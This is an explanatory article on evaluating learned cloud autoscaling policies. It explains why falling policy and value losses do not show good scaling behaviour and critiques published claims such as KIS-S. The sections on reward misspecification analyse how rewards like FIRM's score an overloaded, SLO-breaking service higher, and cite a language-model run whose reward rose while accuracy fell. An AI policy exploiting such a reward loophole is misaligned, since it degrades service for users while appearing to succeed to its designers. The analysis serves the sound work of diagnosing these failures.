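# Evaluating a learned autoscaling policy: training loss, unseen traffic, behavioural tests and the designers' intent

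## What a learned scaling policy does and what its designers want

An autoscaler is software that adds or removes computing capacity for an online service as demand changes. Most autoscalers in use follow a short rule that an engineer can check by hand. A learned scaling policy is an autoscaler that uses a trained model, either to make decisions directly or to forecast the demand they are based on. Training adjusts the model to reduce one number, the training loss. The designers want the service to stay fast all day without spending money on idle machines, a goal that is harder to express as a number. The loss can fall while the policy overspends, drops requests or fails on traffic unlike its training data. Engineers and researchers therefore also evaluate the policy's behaviour through forecasting benchmarks, tests on new traffic and trials on running clusters.

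### Too little capacity and too much

An online service usually runs as several identical copies, or replicas, and a load balancer shares incoming requests among them. *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (Garí, Monge and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes horizontal scaling, which changes the number of running machines, from vertical scaling, which changes each machine's processor capacity and memory. Cloud customers pay for what they rent, so idle replicas cost money.

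Having even one replica too few can sometimes take down the rest, which is a different kind of damage from the known sum that an extra replica wastes. Requests queue, and latency, the time between a request and its answer, climbs. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes what can happen next. Slow requests pile up in memory, clients give up and send them again, and a replica that crashes under the load passes its share to the others, which may then crash too. In the chapter's example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not rescue it, because few servers are up at any moment. If a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 before the service recovers.

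Engineers use a service-level objective (SLO) to specify how much slowness they will accept. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an SLO as a target value or range for a measured quality of the service. The same chapter favours percentiles over averages. In its example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take twenty times as long, and an alarm set on the average would miss large changes in that slow tail. Engineers therefore write objectives such as "95% of requests within 500 milliseconds".

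### The standard rule

Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running services in containers, comes with a rule-based autoscaler, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA). A "pod" is effectively a replica here. *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) reports that the HPA is still the most widely adopted autoscaling mechanism on Kubernetes. Other production systems look much the same. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes production control as reactive and hand-tuned, and classes even Google's Autopilot as a heuristic with machine learning added.

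According to the official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the HPA runs every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired replicas = ceil(current replicas × current utilisation / target utilisation)

where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Take 4 replicas that average 90% CPU use, with a target of 70%. The formula gives 4 × 90 / 70 = 5.14, so the HPA asks for 6. When the two new replicas take their share, average use falls to 60%, the formula gives 6 × 60 / 70 = 5.14, and the count stays at 6.

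The HPA has two ways to keep the replica count from jittering. It does nothing while the ratio of current to target use is within a tolerance band of 10% around 1, which for a 70% target means 63% to 77%. It also has a stabilisation window for removals, applying the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes, so a two-minute lull removes no replicas. Additions have no such window by default. When the HPA is about to scale up, it counts replicas that are still starting as using 0% CPU. In the example, fifteen seconds after the order, four busy replicas at 90% and two starting ones at 0% average 60%, which is below target, so the HPA does not order more.

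Designers control the policy's behaviour mainly through the CPU target they set. Wang and colleagues ran a demonstration web shop for 36 minutes under traffic patterned on Wikipedia's. With a 50% CPU target, 1.00% of requests took longer than 500 milliseconds, compared with 4.71% with an 80% target. The lower target reduced slow requests by making the autoscaler scale more aggressively. The test covered one application and one traffic pattern on a two-node cluster, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

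Whatever its target, the HPA cannot act before load has risen. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, point out that any reactive rule runs late by at least the time a new replica takes to start, which is two to ten minutes for the language-model services they study. They also tested controllers on a real cluster with an artificial start-up delay of 60 seconds and measurements every 15 seconds. A reactive controller that watched the queue began scaling about 90 seconds into the run and had new capacity at 150 seconds. A controller that forecast demand 60 seconds ahead began at 45 seconds and had new capacity at 105. Adding capacity 45 seconds earlier cut the share of requests that missed the latency target from 63.5% to 3.7%. The forecast horizon exactly matched the artificial delay, an advantage the forecasting controller might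 lack elsewhere.

### An example service

A hypothetical small web service runs on 1 to 10 replicas, each able to serve about 100 requests a minute. Its autoscaler makes a decision every 15 seconds, a new replica is ready after 60 seconds, and the SLO is that 95% of requests get an answer within 500 milliseconds. Most of these figures are close to those in the simulator that Zhang, Sun and colleagues built for *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026). The start-up delay is realistic for ordinary business software, for which Straesser, Grohmann and colleagues measured an average of about 35 seconds in *Why Is It Not Solved Yet?* (2022).

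Suppose four replicas are at full capacity serving 400 requests a minute, and traffic jumps to 600. Even if the autoscaler requests new replicas at once, they take a minute to start, and a queue of 200 requests builds up in that time. Two new replicas only match the new traffic, so the queue stays the same length. Adding a third drains it in another two minutes. An autoscaler that reacts instantly therefore still misses the SLO for about three minutes, and it needs seven replicas to clear the queue but only six afterwards. Running ten replicas around the clock would prevent the queue, but if traffic averages 300 requests a minute, it would cost more than three times what the work requires.

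### Forecasters, trained policies and prompted models

Putting a forecaster in front of a scaling rule is one way to gain time. Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026) call this proactive scaling in *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments*. The forecasting models they review range from ARIMA, a classical statistical method, to neural networks such as LSTMs and Transformers. Liu and Hu use a plain moving average. Every 15 seconds, their controller estimates current demand and extends the slope of the last two estimates across the start-up delay. It then adds a capped safety margin based on recent forecast errors and divides the total by the load one replica can serve.

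Suppose the estimate in the example service rises from 380 to 400 requests a minute between two decisions. The controller extends that slope over 52.5 seconds (the delay minus half an interval, because the slope describes the middle of the interval) and forecasts 470 requests a minute. Current demand needs four replicas and the forecast demand needs five, so the controller orders the fifth now, even before adding any margin. A learned version replaces the moving average with a trained network, but the last step is still arithmetic that an engineer can read.

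The other main design learns scaling decisions directly, without a forecast, through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. OpenAI's teaching text *Key Concepts in RL* defines the standard terms. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is the part of the state that the policy receives. For the example service, an observation might include CPU use, request rate, latency, error rate and the number of replicas. An action is one of the permitted moves, such as adding or removing up to two replicas or leaving the count unchanged. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, here a neural network whose parameters are adjusted in training. After each step, the environment returns a reward, which is a number that scores the result. An episode is a run of these steps, and an hour of the example service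 is an episode of 240 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less, and training searches for parameters that maximise the expected return.

Scaling fits this framework because each decision changes the conditions for later ones, as *VERA* (2026), a paper on scaling memory for scientific computing, argues. *VERA* also names Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the preferred training algorithm for autoscaling. The replicas on order are part of the state, but the designers may leave them out of the observation. If they do, the policy receives nearly the same numbers 15 seconds after ordering two replicas as it did before, and it may well order two more. The HPA has an explicit provision for this case, whereas a learned policy must rely on its inputs and training.

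Some recent designs involve no training. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a general-purpose language model every 30 seconds with current measurements and a selection of past episodes. Each episode records the situation, the action and the resulting reward for a single decision. The model proposes an action, and a validator forces it into the permitted range. The system stores only decisions with a high enough reward, which excludes about 30% of them. Storing every decision made the slowest responses 12.1% slower. The model's parameters never change, so this design has no loss curve of its own, but it still depends on a reward, which determines the examples in the prompt.

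### What the designers want, and where it gets lost

The designers of the example service want nearly every user to get a fast answer at any hour, including hours unlike any before. As long as that holds, they want the service to run on as few replicas as it can. The policy should add capacity before a rise in traffic degrades the service, remove it slowly, and keep it from swinging up and down. When measurements are missing or look wrong, the designers prefer too many replicas to too few.

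The designers' goals conflict, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. Straesser and colleagues replayed 24 hours of a company's typical traffic against a reactive rule, a forecaster and a hybrid that averaged the two. Compared with the reactive rule, the forecaster cost 11.1% less but had 3.9% more failed requests, while the hybrid cost 3.9% less and had 0.9% fewer failed requests. The forecaster scored best when cost and failures were weighted equally, but tied with the hybrid when failures got two-thirds of the weight.

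A working policy can diverge from this statement of intent at four steps: from goal to reward, from reward to loss, from training traffic to real traffic, and from simulator to cluster.

A simple reward for the example service, with weights from Zhang and colleagues, subtracts 0.01 per running replica at each step, and a further 1 if the service misses its SLO in that step. Running five replicas for an hour with no miss gives a return of −12. Running three replicas for the same hour, with the SLO missed for one full minute, gives −7.2 − 4 = −11.2. Training will favour the second policy whether or not the designers would. The penalty for a miss is also the same whether the slow requests take 510 milliseconds or 20 seconds.

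Khilji and colleagues argue that an SLO is a condition the system must hold, so making it one term in a sum, to be traded against other terms, is a category error. Google calls it unrealistic to insist on meeting an SLO all the time and recommends an error budget, a rate at which the service may miss it. But an error budget is still a limit, and a fixed penalty per miss sets no limit, so the objection still applies. The SLO is itself a simplification. If the engineers measure it over a whole day of even traffic, a service that fails every request for one hour passes, because an hour is 4.2% of the day.

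Training then optimises a loss, which is a further step away from the designers' goal. A forecaster has no reward, so its designers go straight from the goal to a measure of forecast error. If true demand is 450 requests a minute, forecasts of 500 and 400 have the same squared error, but the first leads to five replicas, which is the right number, and the second to four, which would be overloaded. In reinforcement learning, the loss is usually a stand-in for the return. PPO, as *VERA* summarises it, optimises a surrogate objective that limits how far each update can shift the probabilities of the policy's actions. The limit keeps training stable and is unrelated to web traffic.

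Real traffic can also differ from the training traffic, which is known as distribution shift. Khilji and colleagues name a software release, a marketing event and the arrival of a large new customer as ordinary causes. If the example policy trained on days that ranged from 100 to 500 requests a minute, nothing in training constrained what it does when a campaign brings 800, whereas the HPA formula applies at any level of traffic. Testers look for this weakness with held-out traffic, which they keep out of training and tuning, but the test only helps if that traffic differs from the training data in the ways that real traffic will. Garí and colleagues see policies that keep learning in use as a remedy, because policies trained offline tend to become obsolete, but the mistakes such a policy makes while learning affect real users.

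Avoiding that is a good reason to train in a simulator, but the simulator is the remaining place where the designers' intent can be lost. Khilji and colleagues note that simulators omit contention between programs for the same hardware, and that production measurements arrive late. The delay can be built into the metric itself. The latency percentile on Wang and colleagues' platform covers the previous minute, so in the example service one reading would combine the history of four decisions. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, describes KIScaler, a PPO autoscaler trained only in simulation. Its average reward rose by 75.2% over 100 training episodes, and it handled four traffic shapes without retraining. Its developers had only one graphics processor, and they left open whether the policy would transfer to a real cluster with several.

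Su and colleagues reimplemented two published reinforcement-learning autoscalers, FIRM and AWARE, and trained each to convergence in a simulator based on queueing theory. They then moved the frozen policies to physical machines, where the policies no longer adapted to conditions. Both autoscalers were competitors to the researchers' own system, and the simulator the researchers built for them may be partly to blame. A team that trains a policy in its own simulator runs the same risk, even if training converges, as it did here.

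## Why a falling training loss does not show good behaviour

A forecaster's training loss falls when its predictions get closer to the demand that arrived, whether or not that improves scaling. A reinforcement-learning policy, by contrast, has no recorded right answers to match. PPO and similar algorithms usually train two networks together, the policy and a value network, or critic, which estimates future return. The training program computes a separate loss for each network from the policy's actions and their rewards, but neither loss measures how well the service runs.

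### The policy loss

Policy-gradient methods, from which PPO descends, run the current policy for a batch of episodes and then make the actions that came before high returns more likely. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in the company's teaching text, gives the loss as

loss = −mean(log-probability of the action × weight)

The mean covers every decision in the batch. The log-probability is the log of the probability the policy gave to the action it took. In the simplest version, the weight is the return of the episode that contained the decision.

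The formula comes from differentiating the expected return, which is an average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability under the policy. Changing the policy's parameters changes those probabilities, and the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of the expected return is therefore also an average over episodes, of the return times the slope of the episode's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum of terms for the traffic, the cluster and the policy's own choices. Only the terms for the policy's choices depend on the parameters, so the others have zero slope and drop out. A batch of recorded episodes is therefore enough to estimate this slope, without any model of the traffic. The loss is an expression whose slope is that estimate with the sign reversed.

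The match between the loss gradient and the policy gradient holds only at the current parameters and for episodes that the current policy produced. After one update, the policy would produce a different mix of episodes, so the old batch no longer represents it. Even before the update, only the gradient of the loss is informative, because the loss value does not approximate the expected return, even on average. OpenAI therefore warns that an optimiser can drive the loss on a given batch to minus infinity, and that performance usually collapses when this happens.

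The example service shows how, because all its rewards are negative. Each running replica subtracts 0.01 from the reward per step, and a missed SLO subtracts 1. Suppose the policy has a 45% chance of adding a replica, a 45% chance of leaving the count alone, and a 10% chance of removing a replica. Adding or waiting leads to an hour with a return of −12, while removing leads to a long backlog and a return of −60. The expected return is 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × (−60) = −16.8.

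A batch of ten such decisions contains no removal about 35% of the time. Every weight is then −12, and the loss is 12 × log 0.45 = −9.6, using natural logarithms. Since both sampled actions have negative weights, the optimiser can lower the loss by making both less likely. When each has a probability of 1%, the loss is 12 × log 0.01 = −55.3, but the policy removes a replica, the action missing from the batch, 98% of the time, and the expected return is −59.0. The loss keeps falling without limit as the two probabilities approach zero.

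Practical algorithms avoid this by taking a small step and then collecting new data. Over many batches, removals do appear, with a weight of −60, and training pushes their probability down five times as hard. Most algorithms also subtract a baseline from the return, usually the critic's estimate. OpenAI shows that a baseline which depends only on the situation does not change the slope on average, and in practice it reduces noise. With a baseline of −16.8, the ten decisions above each have a weight of +4.8, and the loss is +3.8 instead of −9.6. The policy and the traffic are the same in both cases, so the sign and size of the loss do not measure how good the policy is.

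PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which makes the stale-data problem worse. To limit this, it replaces the log-probability with the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and clips that ratio so that large policy changes bring no extra gain in the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Ordering in Alloy Nanoparticles* (2025) shows a PPO run in which the return rose while the policy loss fluctuated around zero. It explains that this is normal because the limits keep the ratio close to 1, and sampling noise moves the average slightly up or down from batch to batch. A flat policy loss therefore doesn't show whether the policy is learning, since it is normal in a healthy run but can also occur when the policy learns nothing.

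Clipping also does not ensure that raising PPO's surrogate objective improves the policy. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm that limits each update more strictly. They then measured the true reward along the direction of individual updates. Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With much larger batches, the two rose together again for TRPO but not for PPO. The policies still improved over the whole run, so the surrogate is workable for training, even though a rise in it does not reliably show that the latest update helped.

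### The value loss

Like an ordinary error, the critic's loss normally falls in a working run. But it mostly measures whether the critic's estimates agree with one another, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

The value of a situation is the discounted return the policy can expect from there on. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. True values satisfy the Bellman equation: on average, the value now equals the next reward plus the discounted value one step later. The Bellman error of an estimate V is the gap between the two sides:

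Bellman error = V(now) − [reward + discount × V(next)]

A training program can estimate this gap after every step. The designers would like to know the value error, the distance between V and the true value, but they can rarely compute it because they do not have the true value.

Suppose the reward is −1 at every step, forever. With a discount of 0.99, the true value is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. A critic that values every state at −50 is wrong by 50, but its Bellman error is only −50 − [−1 + 0.99 × (−50)] = 0.5.

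*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains the discrepancy by showing that the Bellman error equals the current value error minus the discounted value error one step later. Errors in the same direction therefore mostly cancel. With a discount of 0.99, a value error of 50 at both steps gives a Bellman error of 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. A critic that is wrong by +1 or −1 at random has a value error one-fiftieth as large, but its expected absolute Bellman error is 1, twice as large. At this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

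A uniform error of 50 would do little harm on its own, because it doesn't change the ranking of actions. The error is harmful when it differs between situations, for instance if the critic's estimates are correct for calm hours but 50 too high for overload. Large Bellman errors then appear only at the few steps where the service moves from one condition to the other, so they barely raise the average over the day.

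Fujimoto and colleagues also show that a critic can have zero Bellman error on incomplete data and still be wrong. If the error is zero in every situation the policy can reach, the value estimates are exactly right, but a finite dataset seldom covers every such situation. For example, the reward may again be −1, with data that contain a single step from situation A to B and nothing about what follows B. A critic that values B at 0 and A at −1 then has zero Bellman error on these data, but it overrates A by 99. Infinitely many other pairs of values fit the data just as well. An autoscaler that learns from a cautious controller's logs has this problem whenever it must value a replica count lower than any the controller chose.

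Experiments with five simulated robots confirmed both results. Fujimoto and colleagues used two methods to estimate the values of an expert policy. One method minimises the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, fits its estimates to targets that it holds fixed for a while and then refreshes. On the humanoid robot, with data from the noisiest version of the expert, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and was off by 10%. On another robot, switching the direct method from the expert's own data to the noisiest data cut its Bellman error from 0.96 to 0.09 but raised its value error from 3% to 50%.

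In the same experiments, however, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated when the data came from the policy under evaluation and all the critics compared were trained by the same method. The Bellman error can therefore serve as a training objective in that setting, even though it cannot rank critics from different methods. The loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no closer to value error than the Bellman error was. This matters because many widely used algorithms, like fitted Q-evaluation, train against fixed targets.

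Measuring the loss on held-out data does not solve the problem either. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) ranked candidate critics by a Bellman criterion on a separate validation sample and found that this ranking need not match the ranking by true value error.

Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap in the critics that PPO and TRPO train alongside the policy. On a two-legged walking task, the critics had a small error on their training targets, even for held-out steps, but their estimates of the actual returns were off by about 50%. The algorithms build those targets partly from the critic's own earlier estimates, so a critic can match its targets and still be wrong about the returns. The critics were still useful, since policies trained without a critic or other baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

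A critic can fit its targets well even when the policy learns nothing. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and two related algorithms to propose recipes for solar cells. With a discount of 0.99, the critics explained 92% to 94% of the variation in their targets by the end of training, but the average reward stayed near that of a random policy. With a discount of 0, which makes only the immediate reward count, the critics explained only 36% to 50%, but all three policies improved substantially, and PPO's average reward rose from −15.7 to −3.9. Choosing between these runs by the critic's fit would therefore have selected the ones that failed. There was only one run per setting. The effect may well be smaller in autoscaling, because each action in this task replaces the whole recipe,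 whereas an autoscaling action might only add a replica to a running service.

*NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for whether artificial agents pick up social norms, notes alongside its own loss charts that the critic's targets change during training. A lower loss therefore need not mean better task performance, and a rising loss may only reflect larger values. The paper treats behavioural tests as more direct evidence.

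### Imitation losses compared with real success

A policy can also learn by imitating recordings of someone doing the task well, such as an experienced operator's scaling decisions. The loss then measures error against known answers, so it ought to be more trustworthy than a critic's loss. Robotics offers the best recent test of this, because researchers there can count successes.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball, and compared their losses with their success in 930 trials on the real arm. Models with a lower training loss succeeded less often. Those trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but had the lowest success rate.

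Within each kind of policy, error on held-out demonstrations tracked success better, but mainly because more training data improved both. Among models with the same training data, held-out error did not predict which would do better. Across kinds of policy, lower held-out error went with worse performance, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. This was partly because Cowling scored the policies over stretches of different length. In 96% of its trials, that policy never moved the arm from its rest position, a failure that no demonstration contains because the demonstrator always moves. For another model that often failed to start, held-out error predicted success well once the arm was moving.

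An autoscaler trained by imitation could have the same blind spot. A competent operator's logs contain few hours in which the service already has a large backlog, so neither the training loss nor a held-out loss from the same logs would show how the policy handles one.

Validation loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of chess-playing robot arms, models trained on 100 demonstrations reached their lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, but at that point they failed every move. By the end of training, their validation loss had more than doubled, yet they succeeded 10% of the time.

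### What the return adds

Training is meant to raise the return, so plotting the return measures progress more directly than plotting a loss. OpenAI advises watching the average return and ignoring the policy loss. The return is also easier to interpret. In the example service, a rise from −20 to −12 means fewer missed steps, fewer replicas or both.

Returns from training episodes can make a policy's progress look better than it is. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, using 30 seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run) for each. They measured each successive policy's real return by running it from 500 fixed starting states. The training curve was generally smoother and rose more steadily than the real one, and drops appeared in it late or in weakened form. It averages the latest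 50 episodes, which several successive policies may have produced, and those episodes include the random actions PPO takes to explore. Returns from as few as five separate validation episodes per policy followed the real return closely.

The real return often fell during training. On the task with the largest drops, the latest policy had typically lost 44% of the gap between the best policy so far and the run's average. Keeping the policy with the best validation return beat keeping the final one in about two-thirds of comparisons, and in every comparison with a severe drop. A team that trains a scaling policy to the end and deploys the final version may therefore discard a better one.

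Even an accurate average return doesn't show how the bad moments are spread. Suppose one policy runs the example service on five replicas and never misses the SLO, for a return of −12 an hour. Another runs on four replicas and scores −9.6 in 99 hours out of 100, but in the remaining hour it misses the SLO at every step and scores −9.6 − 240 = −249.6. Its average is also −12. Users would notice the difference, and so would the designers if they looked at the worst episodes as well as the mean.

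If the return on training traffic rises, the policy is earning more reward, which a falling loss alone does not show. However, more reward does not always mean better behaviour. In the example service, the reward is higher for three overloaded replicas than for five sufficient ones, so the return rises as the policy moves towards overload. A rising return on training traffic also does not show that the policy will work as well on real traffic, or on the cluster instead of the simulator.

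### KIS-S: from converging losses to a claim of generalisation

A published autoscaler shows how easy it is to overlook these gaps. In *KIS-S*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained KIScaler, the PPO autoscaler whose average reward rose by 75.2% in simulation. In their charts, the critic's loss starts high and drops quickly, while the policy loss stays low and stable. They read the two curves as evidence of efficient, stable learning, and conclude that the policy "generalizes across dynamic inference workloads", a property they call essential for unpredictable cloud environments.

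The critic's loss curve supports a modest version of the first claim, that the critic came to fit its targets. The policy's loss curve supports very little, since PPO's clipping tends to keep that loss small whether or not the policy improves. The rising reward is better evidence of learning, and the paper should have relied on it instead.

Training lasted 100 episodes of 300 seconds and cycled through four synthetic traffic shapes: a ramp, a periodic cycle, random variation and a spike. The evaluation used the same four, so the claim that the policy generalises "without retraining" means only that one policy handled all the shapes it was trained on. This is worth knowing, but it does not show that the policy can handle a new shape. One of the policy's ten inputs also identifies the current traffic shape, so it could learn four separate routines and select among them by label. The researchers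 suggest that it developed specialised behaviour for each shape. A live service has no such label, and no valid label would exist for a fifth shape.

The test results are also more mixed than the conclusion implies. The tests compare the policy's 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests get an answer, with that of two fixed deployments, one on a graphics processor and one on ordinary processors.

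| Traffic shape | KIScaler (ms) | Fixed, graphics processor (ms) | Fixed, ordinary processors (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1,000 | 5,800 | 6,700 |
| Periodic | 1,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Random | 1,000 | 2,600 | 5,100 |
| Spike | 1,000 | 370 | 470 |

On the spike, the learned policy's latency was more than twice that of either fixed deployment, although Zhang, Guo and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms both. They attribute the spike result to baselines that were already fast, but fast baselines can explain only a small improvement, not a large loss. KIScaler also has exactly the same latency on four shapes, which is odd because those shapes affected the fixed deployments so differently. The comparison omits the HPA, the controller an operator would most likely be replacing.

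The warning in the training charts was in the rewards, not the losses. When the researchers split the reward by traffic shape, the spike had the lowest average, which they attributed to slow reactions to sudden bursts. A single loss curve combines all four shapes, so it doesn't show which one is weak.

Test traffic is easy to keep separate from training traffic. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains a PPO autoscaler for serverless functions (small programs that a cloud platform starts on demand) on five days of real requests to Microsoft's Azure, and tests it on two other days from the same recording. It repeats the learning-based runs with five further seeds. The test days may still closely resemble the training days, but the policy was not trained on them.

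### What loss curves are good for

None of this makes the curves worthless. They cost almost nothing, arrive with every update and can expose a broken run hours before a behavioural test would. The validation episodes that Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend, by comparison, added about 20% to the cost of training. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists signals that a PPO implementation should record along with the return, and the usual causes when one looks wrong. These are some of them:

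| Signal | What it measures | Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value loss | How far the critic is from its targets | Explodes | Wrong returns, unmarked episode ends, critic learning rate too high |
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in targets that the critic captures | Near zero or negative | Critic not learning useful values |
| Approximate KL | How much an update changed the policy | Jumps above its target | Learning rate too high, too many passes over one batch |
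| Clip fraction | Share of decisions at which PPO's limit applied | Very high | Stale data, oversized updates |
| Entropy | How random the policy's choices are | Collapses early | Too little reward for exploring, reward scale too large |

A typical bug is that the program fails to record the end of an episode. The critic then adds the value of the next, unrelated episode to the last step of the current one, and its estimates can grow without limit. For the example service, a value loss that climbs for hours would be a good reason to stop and read the code before spending money on a cluster trial.

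These warnings are sometimes wrong. In the solar-cell runs where the policy did learn, Zheng and colleagues recorded clip fractions between 0.40 and 0.64 for PPO and a variant of it with memory, so the limit applied to roughly half of all decisions. An engineer who stopped every run with a high clip fraction would have lost both policies. Still, a curve that shoots up or stops changing usually points to something specific to fix, whereas a smooth curve doesn't show how the policy treats users.

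The return needs the same kind of cross-check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning for language models, reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward rises but test results fall, Verma recommends looking first at the separate reward components and at an audit of what the model does.

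## When the reward differs from the goal

Training adjusts the policy to increase its reward, which is calculated by a formula. If the formula rewards keeping processors busy, the policy scores just as well when a backlog of late requests keeps them busy. This fault is called reward misspecification, and it occurs when the formula scores some behaviour above behaviour the designers would prefer. A policy can also serve users badly when the reward is well specified. Training may never find the behaviour that scores best, or the policy may learn something that matches the goal only under training conditions, which is called goal misgeneralisation. All three faults can produce the same graph of slow requests, but each needs a different fix.

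### Telling the causes apart

A simple test is to run a controller the designers already trust, such as the HPA, on the training traffic and score it with the learned policy's reward. Suppose the learned policy keeps only one replica running while requests queue. If its return is higher than the HPA's, the reward is wrong, because it scores queueing above good service. If the HPA's return is higher, the reward ranked the two correctly, and training failed to produce a policy as good as a controller that already existed.

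Running several algorithms on the same reward can also help show whether optimisation caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, built for continuous actions), using the same network size and 50,000 training steps for each. DDPG's policy collapsed to one replica. If another algorithm earns a higher return from the same reward by scaling properly, the collapse is an optimisation failure.

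Neither comparison reveals goal misgeneralisation, because the policy behaves well and scores well on training traffic. When conditions change, the return drops, so the reward still ranks the behaviour correctly. The policy's actions remain orderly but produce the wrong result, whereas a policy that simply breaks down in unfamiliar conditions acts erratically or not at all.

| Cause | On training traffic | When conditions change | Repair |
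|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Bad behaviour outscores a trusted controller | Bad behaviour may still score well | Change the reward |
| Failed optimisation | Bad behaviour scores below a trusted controller | Usually still bad, with a low return | Change the algorithm or its settings |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Good behaviour, high return | Orderly but wrong behaviour, low return | Vary the training conditions |

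The causes can occur together. If an HPA scores higher on the reward than the policy, training fell short, but the same reward may also have a loophole that a stronger algorithm would find.

### The FIRM reward

*FIRM* (2020) is a reinforcement-learning system that sets resource limits for applications made of many small services. Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *AWARE* (2023), adopted its reward and wrote it as

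r = α · SP · |R| + (1 − α) · ΣRU

R is the set of resources included in the reward, such as processor and memory, and |R| is their number. RU is the utilisation of one resource, the fraction of it in use, and Σ adds these fractions over R. SP, for SLO preservation, is 1 when the service meets its latency objective and otherwise the objective divided by the measured latency. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between service quality and utilisation, and the factor |R| keeps these two parts of the reward on the same scale.

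With two resources and an α of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, a service that meets its SLO with both resources at 50% scores 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.50. If SP falls to 0.6, which for a 500-millisecond objective means a latency of 833 milliseconds, and both resources run at 95%, the score rises to 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95) = 1.55, even though the service now breaks its SLO.

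The value of α that FIRM used is unknown. *FIRM* gives none in its definition of the reward or its list of training parameters, and the list in *AWARE* has none either. The nearest published figure is α = 0.3, which Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, used in *SIMPPO* with a nearly identical reward for serverless functions. The problem is worse at that weight. In their version, which halves the scale, meeting the SLO at 50% utilisation scores 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, while a service so overloaded that SP is close to zero, with both resources fully used, scores 0.70.

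Raising α reduces the incentive to trade latency for utilisation but cannot remove it. The reward still rises when SP falls, provided average utilisation rises by more than α / (1 − α) times the fall in SP. An α above 0.53 reverses the ranking in the first example, but even at 0.9, a service with a latency of 525 milliseconds at 95% utilisation scores slightly higher than an on-time service at 50%. SP also penalises extra delay less as latency grows, which is when the penalty matters most. Going from 500 milliseconds to 1 second lowers SP by 0.5, while going from 5 seconds to 50 lowers it by only 0.09.

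This arithmetic shows which outcomes the reward favours, but a policy may be unable to reach them. Few services can fill processor and memory to 95% at once. In FIRM's training, higher reward coincided with faster recovery from SLO violations. *SIMPPO* reports that when each function ran alone, its policies used about 24% more of the processor than a rule-based manager at similar latency. Neither result suggests that the policies found the loophole, though a different workload could make it reachable.

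The formula also casts doubt on Su and colleagues' explanation of why their versions of FIRM and AWARE kept too much capacity when the simulated service was idle. They attributed this to rewards with no cost term, but the utilisation term already rewards removing idle capacity. With α at 0.5, an idle service on four replicas at 10% utilisation scores 1.10, and the same load on one replica at 40% scores 1.40. Unless their version of the reward differed from the published one in this respect, the policies earned less reward than they could have, which suggests that optimisation failed.

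### A target the agent sets for itself

The autoscaler in *Learning to Remember*, the 2026 paper on serverless functions, does not choose replica counts directly. Each minute it picks a CPU target of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the HPA scales to that target. A quarter of the reward's total weight goes to an efficiency term. The term is 1 when actual CPU use is within 10 percentage points of the target that the agent picked, and otherwise

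exp(−((CPU use − target) / 50)²)

The paper calls this a deliberate choice. It argues that a single fixed ideal for CPU use could make the agent and the HPA work against each other and cause the replica count to swing. Scoring the agent against its own target rewards it for picking targets that the HPA can hold.

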